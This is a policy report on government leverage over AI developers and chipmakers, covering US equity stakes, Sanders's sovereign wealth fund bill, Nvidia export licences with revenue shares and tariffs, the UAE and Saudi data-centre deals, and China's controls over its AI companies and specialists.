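By July 2026 the administration had announced about 30 stakes in private companies, worth $26.7 billion, according to a tracker built by Jonathan Hillman's team at the Council on Foreign Relations and cited by Patterson and Mallaby. Many were in minerals, chips and quantum computing. OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested a government stake in AI developers to Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he would soon meet the companies.

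By the start of July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government 5 per cent of the company, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would join. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* quotes a person familiar with the talks calling them "very preliminary", and neither side has announced a deal since.

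*Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out", although Trump had named it as a possible partner and said he had spoken to all the companies. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, which may have made the government an unattractive shareholder. It has, however, proposed sharing the gains from AI through investment accounts that would give priority to people whose jobs are exposed to AI, and Amodei has suggested that taxes on AI companies could pay for income support.

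OpenAI says a public stake would let ordinary Americans share in AI's profits. Sebastian Mallaby suspects that Altman wants to reassure investors before a stock market listing by signalling that OpenAI will get government business. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests the companies may want insurance against regulation. News of the talks came six days after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval. Altman had first raised the idea of a stake more than a year earlier, but the delay gave him a new reason to pursue it.

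A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June would make public ownership compulsory. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in stock. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, and the government could not sell them or use the fund to bail out AI companies. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, a seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block harmful decisions, and a 5 per cent annual payout would give every American more than $1,000.

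The payout is hard to reconcile with the ban on selling. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, which would have to come from company dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, and *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites internal projections of a $14 billion loss at OpenAI in 2026.

Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Even a friendlier Congress would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to enact it, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reports that Trump has been discussing voluntary stakes.

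### Why Congress would probably have to act

Officials could renegotiate Intel's existing grant agreement, which Congress had already funded, but OpenAI has no comparable grant to convert into shares. An existing law lets the Treasury accept donated shares, but only if it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the national debt, which would rule out a permanent fund.

Paying dividends to households would need legislation too, because the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation. Axios mentions Trump accounts, tax-favoured investment accounts for children, as another way to distribute shares. But until the child is nearly 18, the law restricts those accounts to funds that track a broad index of American stocks, so they could not hold OpenAI shares directly.

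Sanders's plan needs Congress because a president can't impose a tax. Its opponents would also argue in court that taking half a company's stock is a seizure of property that requires compensation. Patterson and Mallaby point to a narrower House proposal in the bill to renew the Defense Production Act, which would create a legal framework for government shareholdings. The proposal could strengthen the legal basis for stakes like the one in Intel without forcing any developer to hand over shares.

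### Does a shareholding give control?

The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it brings, as three past cases and the two proposals show.

| Case | Share of ownership | Votes | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 2009 | About 60 per cent | Full | The government named most of the new directors |
| US Steel, 2025 | One "golden share" with no claim on profits | Veto over matters such as closing plants | One |
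| Intel, 2025 | 9.9 per cent | Normally with the board | None |
| Altman's OpenAI proposal | 5 per cent | Not public | Not public |
| Sanders's bill | 50 per cent | Full | Equal representation, according to his plan |

The government demanded its golden share in US Steel as a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. In September 2025 it reportedly used the powers attached to that share to stop US Steel from ending production at a plant in Illinois. The single share has given officials more say over factories than the government's 433 million shares in Intel, because its terms require the government's consent for certain company decisions.

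Intel's voting terms strengthen its management. If every shareholder votes and the government votes its 9.9 per cent with the board, a challenger needs about 55.5 per cent of the remaining shares to win a majority. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would give the government little power by itself because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors. To control the company, the government would need special rights, and Altman's reported proposal doesn't mention any. Sanders's version would give the government much more power. He writes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that its voting shares and board representatives would give the public a direct role in determining AI's future.

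A company may also obey a government that owns no shares in it. In March 2009 the Obama administration pushed out General Motors' chief executive, Rick Wagoner, months before the government received its shares in the company. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, although the government held no shares in it. Officials got their way in both cases because they controlled something the company needed soon. General Motors could not survive without federal loans, and everyone treated the government's permission as necessary in OpenAI's case.

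A small stake might still give a government some influence over a company. Officials have a reason to speak to management more often when the government owns shares, and a company that sought the government's investment may find it harder to refuse other requests. But this influence depends on goodwill, so it could disappear after an election or a quarrel.

### When the regulator is also a shareholder

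Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. Suppose a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent. A 5 per cent stake would lose about $4.3 billion, which is small next to a federal budget of about $7 trillion. The loss might matter more to officials who had promoted the investment and would have to explain it.

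The conflict would be far larger under Sanders's plan. A 10 per cent fall in AI companies' share prices would cost his $7 trillion fund $700 billion and reduce the yearly dividend by about $100 a person. Voters would have a direct reason to oppose regulation that lowered those prices. His commission could use its votes to demand caution, but it would also manage the fund that paid the dividends.

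Evidence from public utilities suggests that the worry is reasonable. In a 2016 study of American environmental enforcement, David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned power plants and water utilities broke pollution and drinking-water rules more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to punish them. But those facilities were wholly publicly owned, and many had trouble raising prices to pay for repairs, so a 5 per cent holding in a profitable company would probably have a weaker effect.

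Partial ownership could also distort competition. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, an export order against Anthropic would make money for the government as OpenAI's shareholder, even if officials had issued the order for sound reasons. Altman's plan for equal contributions would reduce this problem among the largest American developers, but it would not help smaller companies outside the fund or Intel's rivals, whose customers Lutnick has already contacted.

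Ma reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes public stakes because he fears they would draw the government into running AI and let it use models to monitor citizens and enforce "ideological conformity". This is nearly the opposite of the worry about weak regulation, but both worries could be right, because an owner can be too lenient about a company's safety while being too demanding about its politics. Rules that required an independent manager to hold the shares, and barred that manager from contact with regulators, would address part of both problems. A ban on bailouts, like the one in Sanders's bill, would also limit the cost to taxpayers if a developer failed.

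### Why land and power can be worth more than cash

Intel was easy to influence with money because it had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 and was cutting about a quarter of its workforce. A developer that can raise tens of billions of dollars from private investors doesn't have to accept unwelcome conditions for a $1 billion grant.

Land, permits and electricity can give a government more leverage than cash because a company may be unable to buy them quickly at any price. Suppose a finished data centre would earn its owner $500 million a month. A $1 billion grant is worth two months of those earnings, while a federal site with fast permits that lets the centre open a year earlier is worth $6 billion. For the site, the company might accept security rules or a duty to buy American chips that it would reject in return for the grant.

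The federal government can't always deliver this benefit. A site on its land may still need a connection to a privately run grid, and building new power plants takes years. A developer with several suitable private sites can refuse the federal terms, just as one with several investors can refuse a grant.

Access to private money can also change. Mallaby argues that OpenAI's finances are weaker than they look and that it actually raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in its last funding round. If he is right and investors become more cautious, OpenAI could be in the position Intel was in in 2025, with expensive projects under way and few alternatives to the government's terms.

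## Chip export licences and deals with Gulf states

The US government controls where chip companies may sell, so it can give them something valuable without paying them or buying their shares. It restricts chip exports to protect national security, but the restrictions also make permission to export worth money. Since 2025 the Trump administration has required something in return for that permission. Companies have paid cash, and foreign governments have offered investment and promises about security.

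### From 15 per cent to 25 per cent

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to stay within US limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence even for the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The department also required a licence for the MI308, a similar chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. In August, after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, visited the White House, both companies agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these chips in China in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

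Nvidia told investors later that month that officials had not published any rule for the payment, and that paying it could expose the company to lawsuits. The arrangement raised very little. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, so the government's share would have been at most $7.5 million.

On 8 December 2025, Trump offered to let Nvidia sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a higher share, 25 per cent, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Export rules rate chips by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by this measure. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained unavailable in China, though in July 2026 officials were still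 considering a downgraded version, the B30A, Forkast reported.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the offer into a regulation on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences. They now judge each application on its merits if the exporter meets several conditions:

- Total shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. If they have received a million H200s, China can have 500,000.
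- The exports may not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.

Sending the chips through an American laboratory also lets the government collect a tariff on them. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could otherwise ship it straight to China. But the easier review covers only exports from the United States, so the chips have to enter the country first. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a presidential proclamation put a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they arrive on their way to a foreign customer.

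Officials approved the sale of far more chips to China than companies delivered. In licences from December 2025 to May 2026, officials approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had applied to sell, according to House records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), and the rest were AMD's. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, although the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies.

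In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, but in November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips and had no plans to resume, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding permission to import them.

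### What one quarter's sales are worth

Nvidia's $2.4 billion quarter gives an idea of how much money is at stake. Suppose the chips cost 30 per cent of their price to make, Nvidia bears the whole charge, and customs officials value the chips at their full sale price.

| Millions of dollars | No licence | 15 per cent share | 25 per cent tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Paid to the government | 0 | 360 | 600 |
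| Cost of making the chips | 0 | 720 | 720 |
| Left for Nvidia | 0 | 1,320 | 1,080 |

Nvidia is much better off paying the tariff than having no licence. On these assumptions, it would gain from any charge below 70 per cent. That limit would be lower if Nvidia could use the same factory capacity to make chips for customers elsewhere, and its tariff bill would be smaller if the import value were below the sale price.

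The government gains much less relative to its size. Four such quarters would bring in $2.4 billion, enough to run the federal government for about three hours. The revenue is therefore a poor explanation for the policy, though it may help a president defend an unpopular sale. Huang had spent months lobbying for permission to sell the H200, and the decision also followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping.

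### Is it a tax on exports?

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports that the government had called a user fee. The charge rose with the value of the cargo rather than the cost of the services the shipper used, so the Court treated it as a tax. A fee set as a percentage of chip revenue is open to the same objection because it also rises with the value of the goods.

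The Export Control Reform Act separately forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. This objection to the 15 per cent deal may be harder to answer. The government could argue that chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China are not exported from any state, but the fee ban is not limited to exports from a state.

The administration didn't give a full legal defence in August 2025, when its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics. Officials could have argued that the companies had volunteered the money, although neither could get a licence without agreeing to pay.

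ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff of January 2026 may be a way to collect the 25 per cent without breaking the ban on licence fees. Formally, Nvidia pays customs duty on an import rather than an export tax or a licence fee. The president imposed the tariff under a 1962 trade law that lets him restrict imports for national security, and the Supreme Court's ruling against his emergency tariffs concerned a different law.

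A challenger could reply that the chips enter the country only because the licence requires it, and then leave again. Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes the tariff as applying to chips imported for re-export. Companies can normally recover nearly all the duty on goods they re-export, so a tariff aimed at those goods works much like an export tax.

A court is unlikely to settle the question soon. Only someone harmed by the charge can sue, and the obvious candidates, Nvidia and AMD, would be challenging the arrangement that lets them sell and suing the department that decides their next licence applications.

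### What the Gulf states and Washington wanted

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, land and energy, and want to become large suppliers of AI computing. They need American chips to do that at the frontier. The US government wanted their investment and wanted them to choose American technology over Chinese. It also gained a place to build data centres for American companies that were struggling to find enough power at home.

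In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, beginning with a 1-gigawatt centre. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, leads the consortium building it, whose members include OpenAI and Nvidia. Saudi Arabia works through Humain, a state-backed company. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) gives many of the figures for both countries.

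| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Planned data centres | A 5-gigawatt campus, including a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE | A 500-megawatt centre with xAI, and up to 84 megawatts with Nvidia |
| Chips sought | Reportedly up to 500,000 a year, about a fifth of them for G42 | 600,000 for Humain |
| Chips approved in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
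| Investment promised in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Almost $1 trillion |
| Main security terms | Protection against diversion, and closer alignment with American security rules | Security and reporting requirements set by the Commerce Department |

The UAE also agreed to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. That commitment is easier to check than the overall investment promises, which are very large relative to the economies making them. The UAE would have to invest about a quarter of its annual output in the United States every year for a decade. Its funds might have made some of those investments anyway, and neither government has published a penalty for falling short.

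Both countries have received much less than the headline figures suggest. The first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus, with a capacity of 200 megawatts, were complete by 8 December 2026 (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). That is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 per cent of the whole campus. The UAE's ambassador in Washington has announced that a first batch of new chips has arrived (Varghese, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*), but neither government has said how many are running.

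Humain has approval for less than 6 per cent of the chips it wants. It planned to start installing around 27,000 Nvidia processors in the last quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027. An Nvidia executive said in October that the war with Iran had not changed the company's plans in the region (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

### How the bargain changed G42 and Microsoft

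G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had used equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, and its investment arm held shares in Chinese companies. American officials feared that advanced technology could reach China through G42. They could refuse the licences it needed to buy Nvidia's chips, though they could not order it to change its suppliers. In late 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware. Its investment arm also sold its Chinese holdings.

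Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and put its president, Brad Smith, on the board. The two companies signed a binding security agreement that they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft took on much of the work of preventing misuse of the technology, so a private investor was helping to enforce American export policy in a foreign company.

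Microsoft gained access to the UAE market and later received licences for its own data centres there. It said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had allowed it to accumulate chips in the country equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s. In September 2025 the Trump administration had allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more, after what Microsoft described as substantial work to meet updated security terms.

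On 10 July, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) went further by letting the UAE government and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) buy advanced chips without individual licences. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence, except G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Anthropic is not on the list, though it rents computing from some companies that are. Officials did not explain in the notice how they chose the names.

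G42 and Core42 received the same access to chips, but only until 6 April 2027. To keep it after that, they must either "become U.S. companies" or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase. It could mean moving their legal headquarters to the United States, or selling a majority of their shares to Americans. Either step would give the US government more direct authority over a company it has so far influenced mainly through its suppliers.

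The nine-month deadline protects the government's leverage by giving G42 a reason to keep officials satisfied throughout. G42 will need new chips every few years, but it can keep using those it already has, so a permanent permission would have let it buy as many as it could before a change in policy.

The July notice also describes what the UAE gave in return. It says the country "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" in the American military operation against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the decision as a reward for that help. The notice values the UAE's direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Official American statistics put it in the tens of billions, so the notice may count promises or other kinds of investment.

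### The case for selling access

Supporters of these deals argue that a buyer who can't get American chips will eventually buy Chinese ones. Engineers who build on Nvidia's chips also learn its software, and switching later is expensive. A country whose data centres, cloud services and models are American has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

The US can also attach conditions to sales, which it can't do with a ban. Under the January rule, a Chinese buyer must describe its security measures and screen its customers. The Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to catch illegal shipments. If Washington had refused to sell anything, G42 would have had little reason to give up its Chinese suppliers.

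The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is meant to make this approach routine. Groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, applications and security for a foreign country. If officials select a package, they can support it with diplomacy, loans and loan guarantees, though the companies must still obey export controls. Because the government chooses which American developers to help, the programme is also an incentive for them.

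The argument that Gulf states would otherwise buy Chinese chips is stronger for the long term than for the first years of these deals. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. The Gulf states could not have filled a 5-gigawatt campus with the rest. Supporters can answer that Huawei's output will grow, and that countries rarely switch suppliers once they have chosen one for a whole computing system.

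### When a security rule has a price

Giving Washington 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China does nothing to reduce the security risk, because the money goes into general revenue. If the chip was too dangerous to sell, the payment did not change that, and if it was safe, the government had no security reason to block it. Officials can reply that most chips fall between these two cases, and that a modest risk may be worth taking for a large enough benefit. Even so, the limits on quantity and the checks on customers address the security concern much better than the payment does.

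The harm to US credibility could outlast any one sale. The United States has asked the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from selling some chipmaking machines to China, at significant cost to those companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments may be less willing to agree if the United States sells exceptions to its own rules. China has also learned that it can ask for relief from export controls in trade talks, which gives it a reason to withhold something the United States wants.

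Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) describes a House hearing where members and expert witnesses all warned that more American chips could strengthen China's AI industry and its military. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42-2 for a bill to restrict such sales, the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution. Senators added the bill to their draft of the annual defence bill in the summer. A president could veto such a resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of each house to stop a sale the president supported.

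The Gulf deals are easier to defend than the sales to China, because the danger of a chip depends partly on who holds it. Governments have long sold more to their allies. The UAE's help against Iran is some evidence that it shares American aims, but it does little to show whether its companies will keep Chinese customers off their machines. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics fear G42 could end up renting its computing power to Beijing.

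Critics also see a conflict of interest. The July rule provides for favourable treatment of licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. In 2025 MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company part-owned by the Trump family, for a $2 billion investment. World Liberty announced this about two weeks before the governments unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. The White House has denied any conflict, and no public evidence shows that one deal was made in exchange for the other. Still, private motives are harder for outsiders to rule out when officials can bargain more freely over licences.

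### Why chips are a strong source of leverage

Akimitsu found that advanced AI chips depend on near-monopolies in printing machines and packaging, and that three companies supply essentially all the high-speed memory. He also cites research that calls computing power detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that a government can find large clusters of chips, keep particular buyers from getting them, and count how many each buyer has. Governments can't reliably do any of this with ideas or copied files.

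Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can also control chips made and sold abroad if the factory uses certain American technology, software or equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory does, so the Commerce Department can regulate a sale from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

Smuggling weakens this control. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of trying to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. House Democrats are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into suspected chip diversion through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed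 Case* (2026).

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent them in data centres abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. This was easier than smuggling and often legal. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, counted across linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

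The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operators. Its limit on renting chips applies worldwide, so it also covers G42. This limit is harder to enforce than one on shipments, which customs officers can count, because cloud providers have to work out who really owns each customer.

According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Trump left for talks with Xi on the day his administration issued the rule. The rule may have been a sincere response to pressure from Congress. It also gave American negotiators a new restriction they could offer to relax, and gave five more governments a reason to seek a deal like the UAE's.

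Substitutes could eventually weaken American leverage more than smuggling or renting. Chinese chips reduce the value of a licence if they are good enough, and available in large enough numbers, for a buyer to refuse Washington's terms, even if they don't match Nvidia's best. More efficient training methods also help such a buyer by getting more out of weaker chips. A licence is also worth less when the buyer's own government doesn't want the chips. Washington could still charge 25 per cent in November 2026, but by then Nvidia was no longer shipping any H200s to China.

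## China's leverage over its own developers

The Chinese government showed its power over its own companies when it refused to let them import the H200 chips that Washington had approved. It has more ways to pressure a developer than the American government does, and Chinese courts are unlikely to stop it. But it also needs its developers to catch up with their American rivals, which gives the developers some bargaining power.

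### Investor, regulator and buyer

*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) identifies three roles the state plays in its dealings with private AI companies: investor, regulator and buyer. The study draws on company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents.

When the Chinese state invests in a company, it usually takes a minority stake and leaves daily business to the managers, who are often the founders. Its influence comes from board seats and preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. In 2021, for example, a firm owned by three state bodies bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of the three seats on its board. Such "special management shares" have mostly been in businesses that publish news and video, so they may give officials little say over AI research.

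State funds also pay for AI development directly. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Within a few weeks that March, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) took money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. A developer that several cities want to attract can compare their terms. DeepSeek has needed state money less. Its founder's hedge fund paid for its early models, and in October 2026 it reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

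The main regulatory tool is registration. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under the 2024 technical standard, a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of test questions, refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it was supposed to answer. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. The rule doesn't cover research or services offered only abroad, so officials can use it to control a developer's access to the home market but not what the developer trains.

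The state can offer developers orders from ministries and state-owned companies. The Cairo Review notes that the agency supervising the largest state companies has pushed them to invest more in computing, and that the current five-year plan mentions government purchases of computing services. Cities also subsidize computing, and in 2025 Shanghai offered developers 600 million yuan in vouchers to rent computing power.

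Government contracts may also bring data. Economists led by Martin Beraja found that Chinese facial-recognition companies produced more commercial software after winning police contracts that came with more surveillance data. Cheng and Lim reply that contracts and regulations tightly restrict what companies can do with government data, and that companies often use public, synthetic or in-house data instead. Police footage is much less useful for training language models than for training facial-recognition software, so this benefit probably matters less to DeepSeek than to the companies Beraja studied.

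### Orders and bargaining

China's central government sets goals for AI, and local governments pursue them mostly with subsidies, tax breaks and selective enforcement. Cheng and Lim consider the common view that the Communist Party gives orders and companies carry them out partly true but too simple, because companies help to shape the rules. For example, the April 2023 draft of the registration scheme would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. After companies and scholars objected, the final version called for "effective measures" to improve the data and dropped the deadline.

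They acknowledge that the public documents they rely on don't show every channel of state influence. For example, an official's phone call to a founder leaves no contract to study. They published in September 2025, so their evidence also predates the harshest measures described below.

The Cairo Review calls the system "state steering". Beijing has so many ways to guide a company that it rarely needs to seize one. That description fits the evidence better than total control does, but Chinese developers do not bargain as equals. They can argue privately about where to set a threshold or how long they have to comply. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, sued, and won in one of two courts. No Chinese developer is known to have tried anything similar.

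### Permission to travel

The most direct pressure falls on individuals. In March 2025 *The Information* reported that the hedge fund behind DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Since early 2026 the authorities have limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). By late September officials had extended the limits to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need Beijing's permission even for a short trip abroad. Officials reportedly plan to extend them to more people.

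Reports of these limits come from unnamed sources, and the government has published no list. Separate published rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop citizens who break technology export rules from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). People who commit illegal acts abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that officials can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

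If the passport report is right, DeepSeek's owner was helping to enforce the restrictions. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is known to have objected publicly. The executives would find it hard to object when the government can decide whether their children may go abroad.

If the American government tried to take over a laboratory, the researchers could leave. China's travel limits address that problem. But keeping people in the country doesn't make them do good work. Bloomberg also suggested that ambitious specialists may now choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. If so, China will keep today's senior engineers but lose some of their successors.

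### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes AI agents for tasks such as research and coding. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China. After raising $75 million in 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that incorporating in Singapore also let the parent avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies. Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

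Chinese officials began a review almost at once, and in April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Meta had said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it obeyed the order. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told employees to stop using the product (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). Manus announced in August that it would become independent again and delete the user data it had collected since the sale.

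China had little formal power over the American company Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singaporean company, but its practical leverage was much stronger. The *Financial Times* reported in March that officials had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review. Several of Manus's original investors did most of their business in China. Meta's social networks are blocked there, but Chinese advertisers brought it about $18 billion in 2024, which was more than a tenth of its revenue and far more than keeping Manus was worth to it.

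The outcome was not a disaster for Manus, whose annual revenue rate had meanwhile risen from $100 million to about $500 million. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported a planned price of $2 billion, with Tencent among the buyers. At that price, Meta would be selling the company for about 4 times its annual revenue rate, after buying it for 20 times.

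In October the parent company raised more than US$500 million (S$639 million) from investors including Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Manus was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China and a Hong Kong stock listing, though not before 2027. Beijing had therefore regained some influence over a company that had moved away, and other founders learned that relocating to Singapore may not put them beyond its reach.

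### Nvidia's chips or Huawei's

Beijing wants developers to use Chinese chips so that Washington can't cut off their supply, and so that Huawei and other Chinese designers have customers. In 2025, regulators told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. In November of that year, Reuters reported that data centres receiving state money had to use domestic chips. Several provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that ran on Chinese chips, which helped offset the chips' higher power consumption.

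Officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the training runs kept failing, according to the *Financial Times* in August 2025. So the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference (running a finished model), which is less demanding. By December 2026, Ascend 950 chips were handling a substantial share of live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

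Alibaba and ByteDance found another way around Beijing's policy by training some models on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The American rule of 19 November 2026 on renting chips abroad is meant to stop that. If it works, it will reinforce Beijing's policy by pushing some reluctant developers to buy from Huawei.

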